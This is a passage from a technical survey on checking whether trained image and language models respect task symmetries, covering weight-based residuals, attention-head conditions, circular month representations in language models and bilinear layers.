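The invariance loss has a much larger effect. Networks trained with it have a barrier of 0.0019, compared with 0.037 for merging two separate networks trained with the same loss. Networks with built-in symmetry should have a barrier of zero, so their 0.0009 reflects errors in the matching. The networks trained with the invariance loss are nearly as good. In the first layer of one of these networks, almost every filter either is close to symmetric or has a mirrored counterpart. No theorem on layerwise equivariance covers VGG11, but these results suggest that when a network's output is nearly symmetric,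 its layers are too.

Bökman and Kahl also tested ResNet50, a deeper network with skip connections, on ImageNet. Merging lowered accuracy by 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points for networks trained with two standard recipes, and by about half a point for networks trained with an invariance loss. Jordan and co-authors had earlier reported a 20-point drop from merging two separate ResNet50s.

Four other ResNet50s, trained without labels, don't fit the pattern. Their training methods reward similar representations for altered versions of the same image, including mirrored ones. These networks lost between 6 and 12 points when merged. Three of the four had more symmetric outputs than the networks trained with labels, with an asymmetry of 0.16 to 0.17 compared with 0.23 to 0.28. Bökman and Kahl call this curious and don't explain it. The matching may have missed good permutations, or these networks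 may encode the symmetry in a way that reordering channels can't express.

### What a test on the weights alone would compute

Bökman and Kahl's method uses images both to match the channels and to measure accuracy, so it doesn't test the weights alone. A low barrier also doesn't imply a low symmetry residual, because filters that hardly affect accuracy can be very asymmetric without raising the barrier. Conversely, small errors in many layers can add up to a large loss of accuracy even if every residual is small.

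A test that used only the weights could go through the network layer by layer:

1. In the first layer, mirroring leaves the colour channels in place, so $P_0$ is the identity. Mirror every filter, compute its distance to each original filter, and choose the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. This gives $P_1$.
2. Use $P_1$ as the input permutation of the next layer, find that layer's output permutation in the same way, and continue to the end of the network.
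3. In each layer, compute the symmetry residual,

$$r(\psi) = \frac{\|\psi - P_1^\top\,\tau(\psi)\,P_0\|^2}{4\,\|\psi\|^2}.$$

In the three-filter example, the residual is 0. Changing $(-1,0,1)$ to $(-0.9,0,1)$ raises it to 0.05%.

Searching for partners lowers the residual expected from random weights. If every channel's partner is chosen in advance, the expected residual is 50%. But the first layer of VGG11 has 64 filters with only 27 weights each, so some random filters will resemble the mirror images of others. By a rough calculation, choosing the best pairing lowers the random residual to about 30%. The right baseline is therefore random weights after the same search. In later layers, filters have hundreds of weights or more, so close matches by chance are much rarer.

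Bökman and Kahl found many filters with weights close to zero. These unused filters were the main reason their matching failed even in networks with built-in symmetry, so an analyst should remove them before looking for pairs. In a ReLU network, the two filters in a pair can differ by a positive factor, which Bökman and Kahl's search didn't consider, so the analyst should also put the filters on a common scale.

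Even with a residual of zero in every layer, ResNet50 wouldn't be exactly symmetric at the usual image width of 224 pixels. Some of its layers compute only every other position, starting from the left edge. In a row of four, they use positions 1 and 3, but starting from the right they would use 4 and 2. In a row of five, they use 1, 3 and 5 from either side. All of these layers receive maps of even width when images are 224 pixels wide, and maps of odd width when images are 225 pixels wide.

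For ResNet50 with the invariance loss, changing the width from 224 to 225 lowered the output asymmetry from 0.070 to 0.002 and the merging barrier from 0.005 to 0.00007. Without the invariance loss, the same change lowered the asymmetry but raised the barrier from 0.038 to 0.056. The one-pixel defect therefore does not explain why ordinary training fails to produce exact copies.

### Tanh and GELU networks on CIFAR-10

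Shahverdi and colleagues used small networks to show how the nonlinearity affects the copies. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, either to classify the images or to reproduce them (autoencoding). The first hidden layer had 64 neurons with tanh or GELU, and later hidden layers used GELU. In the second half of training, they added a loss that encouraged mirror symmetry of the output but did not constrain individual layers.

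In the tanh networks, most first-layer filters are symmetric or have a mirrored copy, sometimes with the opposite sign. Mirroring the image therefore reorders the hidden neurons and flips some of their signs, which is exactly what tanh permits. In the GELU networks, especially the autoencoder, many filters instead have a copy that is negated but not mirrored. Such pairs can pass a number through the nonlinearity unchanged, as the section on layerwise equivariance describes.

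To measure the symmetry, Shahverdi and colleagues fitted the matrix $A$ that makes $A f(x)$ best approximate the hidden state on the mirrored input. They allowed any matrix, including ones incompatible with the nonlinearity. They fitted $A$ after the first nonlinearity and again after the second linear map. For comparison, they repeated the measurements with up-down mirroring, which the training didn't reward. The table gives the median relative errors.

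| | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first nonlinearity, left-right | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| After first nonlinearity, up-down | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| After second linear map, left-right | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| After second linear map, up-down | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Squared, to make them comparable with a symmetry residual, the error of 0.40 becomes 16% and the error of 0.029 becomes less than 0.1%.

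In the GELU autoencoder, the error falls from 0.40 to 0.11 after the second linear layer. This fits the explanation based on pairs of opposite neurons, whose effect appears only after that layer. This network would fail a check of the first layer alone, even though much of the symmetry reappears after the second.

The up-down comparison is less informative for autoencoders than for classifiers, because a perfect autoencoder would also be symmetric under up-down mirroring. The GELU autoencoder's error of 0.11 isn't far below its error of 0.18 for up-down mirroring. The gap is much larger in the GELU classifier, where the corresponding errors are 0.064 and 0.42.

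Shahverdi and colleagues got these numbers by running the first layers on random noise, so this isn't a pure weight test either. But noise, unlike photographs, rules out a symmetry that depends on features occurring in both orientations in the same image. The low errors of the tanh networks therefore suggest that the symmetry is in the weights. However, the networks are only illustrations. Their performance was modest, and Shahverdi and colleagues penalised large weights unusually strongly to make the filters easier to recognise.

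### Rotated copies in other architectures

For a broader survey, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) automated the search for copies in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* Their method compares channels' activity on images, although Bökman and Kahl describe it as counting filters with transformed copies. For each channel, it correlates the response to a rotated image with every channel's rotated response to the original image, and keeps the highest correlation. A separate invariance score compares the channel only with itself.

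Bruintjes and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits in three versions of the task. In one, the digits were upright. In another, they were randomly rotated and the network had to ignore the rotation. In the third, it had to report the rotation as well as the digit. In the early and middle layers, the equivariance score was much higher than the invariance score, which suggests that the network keeps rotated copies of a feature in separate channels. (Part of the gap is automatic, since the best of 20 channels will match at least as well as a single one.)

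The three versions of the task gave similar scores in all but the late layers. Rotated copies of filters in early layers are therefore not evidence that the task has rotational symmetry, and an analyst shouldn't infer from them what the rest of the circuit computes.

Bruintjes and colleagues also found that widening a network lowered its score for shifts of the image. Chance matches can't explain this drop, because they become more likely with more channels and would raise the score. The researchers suggest that small networks learn equivariant features because these represent images more compactly.

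They also compared four large convolutional networks with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, and with MLP-Mixer, a related design without attention. The two patch-based networks had lower scores for both shifts and rotations in the early and middle layers. After the final averaging over positions, however, the vision transformer had the highest rotation score of all six. The lower scores may partly reflect the measure, which looks for a matching channel and would not detect a rotation that a transformer represented by mixing many channels.

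Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid this restriction. They compare the similarities between images' hidden-layer activations before and after rotating all the images. If the hidden action is orthogonal, exact equivariance leaves these similarities unchanged, whether or not the action mixes channels. Their measure is analogous to the Gram matrix test, but uses activations instead of weights. Across several architectures and tasks, they found that training on transformed images usually made hidden layers more consistent.

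### Attention heads in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, a symmetry can also exchange attention heads. Shahverdi and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 autoencoder with eight heads and looked at which parts of an image each head attended to. When they mirrored the image, most heads' attention was roughly mirrored, but the first and fifth heads also swapped attention patterns.

Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*, give a condition for this that involves only weights. Each head $h$ has a matrix $M_h$, the product of its query and key weights, which determines where the head attends. It has another matrix $R_h$, the product of its output and value weights, which determines what information it moves. Suppose that the group acts orthogonally on the features of each token, that there are at least three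 tokens, that all the $M_h$ are different, and that no $R_h$ is zero. The attention layer is then equivariant if and only if, for every head $h$ and group element $g$, some head $h'$ satisfies

$$M_{h'} = \rho_{\text{in}}(g)\,M_h\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^{-1}, \qquad R_{h'} = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,R_h\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^{-1}.$$

If several heads have the same $M_h$, they count as one cluster, and the condition applies to the sum of their $R_h$.

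Equivalent choices of query and key weights have the same $M_h$, so a weight check gives the same result for all of them. The theorem also holds in both directions for a layer with softmax, so a single attention layer, unlike a ReLU layer, can't be symmetric without this structure. A failed check therefore shows that the layer isn't symmetric, as long as $\rho_{\text{in}}$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ are right. The theorem doesn't determine which heads the group exchanges. Even for three heads and the rotations of a ring of six positions, Ông and Bökman count 33 possible arrangements, including those with inactive heads.

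The condition was tested on a vision transformer with the eight rotations and reflections of a square. All blocks except the last were equivariant by design, and the last had to learn the symmetry. Comparing the weights of pairs of heads showed that the symmetries permute four of the heads among themselves and leave each of two others in place. A network trained on addition modulo 24 had a similar structure, in which the $M_h$ of 12 heads formed a single family.

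This experiment comes closer to a pure weight check than the other vision experiments described here. It works because the earlier blocks are equivariant by design, which fixes $\rho_{\text{in}}$ for the last layer. In an ordinary vision transformer, the analyst would first have to find out how a rotation acts on the token features, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

*When Geometry Aligns* (2026) describes an experiment on an ordinary pretrained vision transformer, ViT-B/16, that probably doesn't show whether the model's weights respect mirror symmetry. The experiment mirrored the positions of the patch tokens midway through the model. In the one head shown, attention stayed on the same parts of the object but moved to the mirrored location. The same would happen with random weights, because the model's later blocks treat the patch tokens as an unordered set, so rearranging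 the tokens rearranges the attention in the same way.

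## Language models: where a weight check can be applied

One part of a weight check is easier for text than for images, because exchanging two words throughout a text only reorders the vocabulary. The analyst therefore knows exactly how the symmetry acts on a language model's inputs and outputs, but the hidden layers remain difficult. Researchers have found circles and waves in how language models represent months and numbers, and have read some of them directly from the weights. But none of the studies below tests a language-model circuit for a task symmetry using weights alone.

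### Tasks with a usable symmetry

Calendar questions have the simplest symmetry. If the question is which month comes six months after August, moving the starting month forward by one moves the answer forward by one. The months form a ring of 12, with January following December, and the days of the week form a ring of 7.

In ordinary addition, raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. But numbers don't wrap around, and a model has single tokens for only some of them (up to 520 in GPT-2-XL), so every shift moves at least one number outside that range. The analyst can still test whether the dot product of two numbers' embeddings depends only on their difference.

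Swapping two names can also be a symmetry of a task. In "Anna lent Ben a book, so Ben thanked", the next word should be "Anna", and if the names are swapped throughout, it should be "Ben". But names differ in gender and frequency, which matter elsewhere in text, so treating them differently helps a model predict other text. Swapping items in an unordered list is a harder case still, because it moves tokens to new positions. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the architecture already treats positions differently.

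### Tables between tokens

Let $E$ be the embedding, with one column per token, and let $U$ be the unembedding, with one row per token. As before, $M_h$ is the query-key product of attention head $h$ and $R_h$ is its value-output product. Three combinations of these matrices are tables with a row and a column for each token:

| Product | Entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ |
|---|---|
| $E^\top E$ | The dot product of their embeddings |
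| $E^\top M_h E$ | The attention score that head $h$ gives to $j$ when it looks from $i$ |
| $U R_h E$ | How much head $h$ raises the score of $i$ as the next word when it attends to $j$ |

The symmetry acts on both sides of each table by reordering tokens, so there is no need to find how it acts on the hidden space. Any invertible change of coordinates in the hidden space leaves the second and third tables unchanged, and any orthogonal change leaves the first unchanged. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, each distance between tokens has its own attention table.

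For the months, we keep only the 12 relevant rows and columns. Each table must then be circulant, meaning each row is the row above it shifted by one place. A circulant table has 12 free numbers out of 144, so a random table has an expected residual of 92%. For 50 interchangeable names, the table must have one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. A head that copies names would have a large diagonal value.

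The Gram matrix $E^\top E$ needs a different baseline, because twelve random vectors with 4,096 entries each already give a residual of only about 0.3%. A more informative measure is the share of variance in the 66 dot products between different months that calendar distance explains. This share is 100% under exact symmetry and about 8% for random vectors.

### Normalisation and skip connections

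Before each layer, a typical language model normalises each token's vector. It divides the vector by its length, up to a constant, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Some models first subtract the mean of the coordinates. The subtraction and the multiplication are linear, so the analyst can absorb them into the next weight matrix.

Dividing a vector by its length isn't linear. In the first layer, the analyst can simply normalise each column of $E$ before computing the attention tables, at least in models that don't add position vectors to the embeddings. In later layers, the length depends on the rest of the text. The division still commutes with an orthogonal hidden action, which preserves lengths, but generally not with one that stretches some directions more than others.

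Skip connections are a bigger obstacle. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a head in a late layer reads the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Its table $E^\top M_h E$ covers only the direct path from the embedding. Other paths run through neurons, which are nonlinear, so we can't multiply the matrices together. If a late head's table fails the check, the head may be reading the months in a different form. The theorems on layerwise equivariance also don't cover skip connections.

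### Why months form a circle

The embedding table is the easiest to analyse. Let $c_d$ be the dot product of two months that are $d$ months apart. If the Gram matrix is circulant, it contains only seven different numbers, $c_0$ to $c_6$, compared with up to 78 in general. Multiply it by the list of values $\cos(2\pi km/12)$ for the months $m = 1, \dots, 12$. Since $c_d = c_{12-d}$, the sine terms cancel, leaving

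$$\sum_{d=0}^{11} c_d \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi k(m-d)}{12}\big) = \lambda_k \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi km}{12}\big), \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} c_d\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi kd}{12}\big).$$

The same holds for the sines, with the same $\lambda_k$. The cosines and sines are therefore eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, and these eigenvectors determine the principal components of the embeddings, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. For each $k$ from 1 to 5, the cosine and sine components span a plane in which the months lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt{\lambda_k/6}$.

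The symmetry doesn't determine which circle is largest. If the $k=1$ circle is largest, a plot of the top two components shows the months in calendar order. If the $k=5$ circle were largest, the plot would still show a circle, but each month would sit next to the months that come five months before and after it.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) explains both the circle and the order. It starts from word embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. The dot product of two embeddings approximates how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. For two months in English Wikipedia, this quantity depends almost entirely on the interval between them and falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The Gram matrix is then circulant, and the slowest wave,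 $k=1$, has the largest amplitude. For example, if the correlations decay over three months, the first circle has about three times the variance of the second.

Other patterns in text can distort the geometry. "May" is also a verb, so its embedding lies off the circle of months, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed most of the principal components. The embeddings of historical years form an open curve instead of a circle, with kinks at the two world wars.

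When Karkada and colleagues removed all month-month co-occurrences from the statistics and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" occur more often near some months than others, which gives the months an order indirectly. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circular order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

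A circulant Gram matrix is therefore weak evidence that a model has a circuit for calendar arithmetic, because the statistics of ordinary text already produce it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 represents weekdays and months in circles but has only trivial accuracy on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

The evidence for circles in full language models comes mostly from activations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts, and found circles in the top two components of the hidden states at layer 30 of Mistral and layer 5 of Llama. Karkada and colleagues ran prompts through Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. "May" stayed off the circle in every layer when the prompt was a single month, but the distortion faded when the prompt made clear that the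 word was a month. A check of the raw embedding would probably count "May" as a broken symmetry, even though later layers can repair it.

### Waves in the embeddings of numbers

For numbers, the weights can be read directly. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) split each coordinate of GPT-2-XL's embeddings for the 521 number tokens into waves along the number line. The waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, and the embeddings of other pretrained models had similar patterns.

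Like the isotypic shares in the group networks, this measures how much of the embedding lies at each frequency, not whether the embedding has the symmetry. For the Gram matrix to be circulant, the cosine and sine parts at each frequency must also have equal length and be orthogonal, and different frequencies must be orthogonal to each other. The embeddings may violate these conditions, since a plot by Zhou and colleagues groups the numbers partly by whether they are multiples of 10. If multiples of 10 are embedded differently from other numbers, shifting by 1 isn't a symmetry of the embedding, though shifting by 10 might be.

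These embeddings help a model learn to add, whatever their exact symmetry. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on addition from random weights, and it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it pretrained embeddings and kept those fixed, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

Their other results require forward passes. In a version of GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition, they filtered waves out of the layers' outputs. Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers (the layers of neurons between attention layers) lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, and wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers lowered accuracy to 78.4%, and wrong answers were off by less than 6. The slow waves thus seem to determine the approximate size of the answer, and the fast waves its last digit.

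*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) also works from activations. It models each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with several circles. In some layers, the helix for $a+b$ alone, which has nine parameters, fits the hidden states at the last token better than the top 27 principal components do. The paper argues that three models turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, as the small networks do for modular addition.

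### Llama adds months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating its circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

They located the addition by searching for small subspaces of the activations that carry a given piece of information. Copying the contents of such a subspace from one prompt to another changes the answer predictably. The model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a calendar prompt at that point tends to produce "February", and copying in the other direction tends to produce 14. At the last token, a circle of months appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

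The hidden states at layer 18 contain circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, whether the prompt is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. On the circle with period 10, adding one month is a rotation of 36 degrees, so adding twelve months is a rotation of 432 degrees, which ends 72 degrees past the starting point. Under the calendar's symmetry, twelve steps must return to the start, so an analyst who tested this layer for a ring of 12 would be testing the wrong group.

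Llama's answers also break the calendar symmetry. A circuit that respected shifts of both inputs exactly would answer either every month question correctly or none (apart from ties). Llama answers 82% correctly when the interval is at most 12 months, and most of its errors are on questions that cross the end of the year. It often computes the right sum but fails to convert it to a month.

Feucht and colleagues then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output weights overlap most with the subspace for the sum. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. The neurons fall into clusters by period, and each cluster's output weights point into the plane of the circle with the same period. This evidence comes only partly from weights, because both the subspace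 and the planes came from activations.

A weight check on these neurons would have to allow for their form. With hidden state $h$, each neuron adds

$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)\,d$$

to the residual stream, where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $g$, $u$ and $d$ are the neuron's weight vectors. Multiplying $u$ by any nonzero number and dividing $d$ by the same number changes nothing, so the hidden action can flip signs as well as reorder neurons. This matters for the two neurons with period 2, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Adding 1 to the sum should exchange their roles, so they should write in opposite directions. Their output weights point in almost the same direction within the subspace, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. But one of them always has a negative activation, so in practice they do write in opposite directions. A check that allowed only positive rescaling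 would miss this.

### Bilinear layers

Some researchers avoid the problem of the hidden action by changing the architecture. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input and has no other nonlinearity. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use such layers because their weights can be analysed without data. Output $k$ of a bilinear layer is

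$$f(x)_k = \sum_h D_{kh}\,(l_h \cdot x)(r_h \cdot x) = x^\top B_k\, x,$$

where $l_h$ and $r_h$ are the two sets of incoming weights of neuron $h$, $D_{kh}$ is its outgoing weight, and $B_k$ is a symmetric matrix. Pearce and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of these matrices and find that a few of them account for much of the layer, in image classifiers and language models as well as toy tasks. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones.

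For a symmetry check, the advantage is that the function determines each $B_k$ uniquely. The layer is equivariant exactly when

$$\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^\top B_k\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g) = \sum_j \rho_{\text{out}}(g)_{kj}\,B_j \quad \text{for every } g \text{ and } k,$$

which doesn't involve the hidden neurons at all. Take a single neuron that computes $x_1x_2$, with $l = (1,0)$ and $r = (0,1)$. Swapping the inputs leaves the product unchanged, but a check of $l$ alone would give a residual of 50%. The matrix $B$ has $\tfrac12$ in both off-diagonal places and zeros on the diagonal, so it passes.

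*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to deep networks, including transformers in which products replace the softmax. Its tensor similarity, $\operatorname{sim}(f, f')$, is the cosine of the angle between two networks, computed layer by layer from their weights without running them. It equals 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. It also equals the similarity of their outputs averaged over Gaussian random inputs.

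They used the measure to compare checkpoints of a network during training, not to test for task symmetries. The step to a symmetry test is short, however. Let $f_g(x) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)^{-1}f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x)$ be the transformed network. If the representations are orthogonal, the share of the whole function that breaks the symmetry is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\operatorname{sim}(f, f_g).$$

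This follows because averaging over the group is an orthogonal projection. Under the swap, the share is 0 for $x_1x_2$ and a third for $x_1^2$. The earlier bound on output error becomes very loose in deep networks, but this formula is exact at any depth.

A measure of this kind can detect behaviour that ordinary test data don't reveal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. They compared how sharply different similarity measures separated checkpoints from before and after this training. The separation was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.15 for a direct comparison of weight matrices and 0.24 for tensor similarity. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that test requires knowing the trigger.

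The method's largest demonstration was on a two-layer attention model trained on text. The method doesn't apply to models such as Llama, because their softmax and SiLU functions aren't polynomials. It also weights inputs according to a Gaussian distribution, so a network that is symmetric only on real text would appear to break the symmetry.

### Estimating the hidden action from activations

For ordinary networks, another option is to estimate the hidden action by running the model. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) does this for image models. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A standard one may need a separate feature for each orientation of the same shape. The paper's version learns features that stay the same when the image turns, and a matrix $M$ that predicts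 how a quarter turn changes the activations. The table gives the share of variance that $M$ explains, next to the share explained by assuming the activations don't change.

| Model | Learned matrix | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 |
| Fully connected autoencoder, shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| Galaxy classifier | 0.942 | 0.908 |
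| Blood cell model | 0.883 | 0.777 |

The convolutional autoencoder gives the clearest result because its activations change a lot and a single matrix predicts the change. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier version of the work, reports the same for autoencoders trained on synthetic images. In the vision transformer and the galaxy classifier, most of the score comes from activations that barely change. Classifiers trained on the new autoencoders' features or reconstructions were more accurate than those trained on the features or reconstructions of ordinary autoencoders, often even when the new autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately.

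With such matrices for two neighbouring layers, an analyst could test the weights $W$ between them by comparing $WM_{\text{in}}$ with $M_{\text{out}}W$. Erdogan and Lucic don't do this or study language models. Estimating the matrices for the months of the year would need extra care, because twelve vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent. Some matrix therefore moves each month exactly onto the next, even if the vectors are random. The matrix would be informative only if it also worked on new prompts or was orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix that shifts the months exists only if their Gram matrix is circulant.

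## What a broken symmetry means

If an analyst tested Llama's month-adding neurons for the symmetry of a 12-month ring, the test would fail because the model adds months as ordinary numbers. But a large residual alone wouldn't identify this cause, because several other faults in the network or the analysis also produce one.

The analyst can narrow down the possible explanations for a failed check by running the whole network on some inputs and on transformed versions of them. If the outputs transform correctly but a layer fails the check, the network has the symmetry, at least on those inputs, and the check missed it. If the outputs break the symmetry too, the network doesn't have it, and the analyst has to find out why.

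### When the output is still symmetric

A large residual may mean that the analyst assumed the wrong hidden action. The Gram matrix test doesn't depend on that assumption, so if it passes while the residual is large, some other orthogonal action fits the layer. The analyst can then search for the reordering of neurons that gives the lowest residual. This search will always return some reordering, so it's best to fit the action on one layer and test it on the next.

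Unused and duplicate neurons can also make a network fail the symmetry test. Removing or merging them lowers the residual without changing the outputs. Stander and colleagues ran a related test on 128 networks trained on $S_5$. They removed every neuron for which no subgroup gave a coset ratio below 1, meaning that no subgroup's cosets helped explain its weights. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. When they lowered the threshold to $10^{-7}$, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and the median accuracy was still 100%, though many networks stopped working.

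If pairs of neurons with opposite weights bypass the nonlinearity, the error is large after the first layer but much smaller after the next linear map. Shahverdi and colleagues saw this in their GELU autoencoder.

The analyst may also have left neurons out of the circuit. Suppose the circuit for the distance network from the first section includes only the neuron that computes $x_1 - x_2$. Swapping the inputs turns its weights $(1,-1)$ into $(-1,1)$, and the residual is 100%. The missing neuron has those transformed weights, so adding it lowers the residual to zero. To look for missing neurons in other circuits, the analyst can transform the weights of each neuron in the circuit and search the rest of the layer for a match.

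### Circuits that compensate for each other

Two components can each break a symmetry and still respect it together. Take two linear maps that read the same pair of numbers and add their outputs:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Under the swap, the projection of $W_1$ is half the identity matrix, the average of $W_1$ and $PW_1P = W_2$. Subtracting this from $W_1$ leaves a matrix with $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ on its diagonal, so its squared norm is $\tfrac12$. The squared norm of $W_1$ is 1, so the residual is 50%. $W_2$ also has a residual of 50%, but $W_1 + W_2$ is the identity matrix, which has a residual of 0.

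The projection is linear, so the leftover of a sum is the sum of the leftovers. Two linear components therefore compensate for each other exactly when their leftovers are opposite. In this example, each matrix is the swapped copy of the other, so an analyst could just as well say that the circuit was drawn too small. But a compensating component can also look quite different. The matrix

$$W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

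has a residual of only 4%, but its leftover is also the opposite of $W_1$'s. In the sum $W_1 + W_3$, every entry is 2, so the sum passes. An analyst who looked only for components with large residuals would miss $W_3$.

Adding matrices works only for components that feed into the same place without a nonlinearity between them. Otherwise, the analyst has to run the network. If setting the suspected component to zero makes a symmetric output asymmetric, the component was compensating. For example, the three-neuron network for the maximum computes $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Neither term is symmetric under swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$, but their sum is.

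### When the output breaks the symmetry too

The network may have a different symmetry from the one the analyst tested. The single residual doesn't show this, but the commutation errors for individual group elements can. If a matrix commutes with the transformations for $g$ and $h$, it also commutes with those for $gh$ and the inverses, so the elements that pass the test always form a subgroup. For example, on a ring of four positions, the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 2, 1, 2 has a residual of 10%. It commutes with a shift by two places but not with a shift by one, so its symmetry group has two elements instead of four.

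This method can reveal only subgroups of the group tested. Feucht and colleagues had to look at what Llama computes to find that it adds months in base 10.

Another possible cause is that the training data lack the symmetry. Then the network performs well on new data of the same kind, but its outputs change when the inputs are transformed. If important features always occur in both orientations, mirroring whole photographs leaves the output unchanged, so the analyst has to show the network a feature in only one orientation to reveal the asymmetry. The sign circuit of $S_5$ fails for a similar reason, since it is symmetric on one-hot inputs but not on blends of them.

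The analyst can also add the missing transformed examples to the training data and retrain. If the data caused the asymmetry, it should shrink. In Bökman and Kahl's VGG11 networks, adding mirrored images lowered the output asymmetry by only about a third, so the original data explained at most part of it.

Finally, the network may have memorised its training examples without learning the general rule. It will then do badly on held-out examples of the same kind, which distinguishes this case from asymmetric data. If training continues until the network generalises, the symmetry should appear at about the same time. In one of the $S_5$ networks, Stander and colleagues found that the median coset ratio was about 1 until late in training. Treating the whole group as a single coset also gives a ratio of 1, so the typical neuron had no coset structure at that stage. The ratio then dropped to almost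 zero as the loss on held-out pairs became small.

A general rule can be accurate without being exactly symmetric. The modular addition networks that approximate an integral have too few neurons for exact equivariance, but they still answer almost every question correctly. A failed symmetry check is therefore not evidence that a network gives wrong answers.

### Comparisons for a residual

A residual means little without comparisons. The most useful comparison is with a symmetry that the task lacks, preferably one that leaves as many free weights as the symmetry being tested, so that random matrices would have the same expected residual for both. Shahverdi and colleagues used up-down mirroring, which is a weaker comparison because the autoencoding task has that symmetry, even though their training didn't reward it. If the task involves months, the analyst can shuffle their order. Almost ten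 million cyclic groups move 12 months around a ring, and only one follows the calendar's order. If the weights respect the calendar, the true group should give a lower residual than nearly all of a thousand shuffled ones.

Comparisons with random or untrained weights show how much of the measured symmetry comes from the architecture or from the measure itself. Wu and colleagues compared networks trained on $S_5$ with untrained networks and with idealised versions of the trained ones. For each permutation $z$, they took the 120 pairs $x, y$ whose product is $z$, and divided the standard deviation of the correct answer's score by its mean. This ratio is zero for an exactly bi-equivariant network, but it can also be zero for other networks because it ignores the scores of wrong answers. Adding the same large constant to every score would also bring it close to zero without changing the network's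 answers. A low value is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

A network with built-in symmetry is also a useful comparison because it should pass the test. If it fails, the procedure is at fault, as when Bökman and Kahl's matching paired the wrong channels.

Testing a circuit takes several training runs because results can vary a lot between seeds. About half of Wu and colleagues' 100 networks departed from the ρ-set account, although all had the same architecture and task. In Bökman and Kahl's VGG11 experiment, mirrored training images lowered the merging barrier by 0.010, but the barrier varied between runs by 0.005 to 0.006. If this variation is roughly normal, comparing one network trained with mirrored images to one trained without them would rank the two wrongly about one time in ten. The invariance loss had a much larger effect, which would show up in almost any pair of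 runs.

### Replacing the weights by their projection

The residual measures how much of a matrix breaks the symmetry, but not whether the network uses the symmetry-breaking part. To find out, we can replace $W$ with its equivariant projection $P(W)$ and measure the change in task loss. If the loss stays the same or falls, the symmetry-breaking part was noise. If the loss rises sharply, either the network relied on that part or the projection assumed the wrong hidden action.

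Any large enough change to the weights will damage a network, so this experiment needs its own comparisons. One is to subtract a random matrix with the same norm as the leftover. Another is to project onto the intertwiners of a symmetry the task lacks. If projecting onto the intertwiners of the true symmetry does much less damage than either, the network depends mainly on the symmetric part of its weights.

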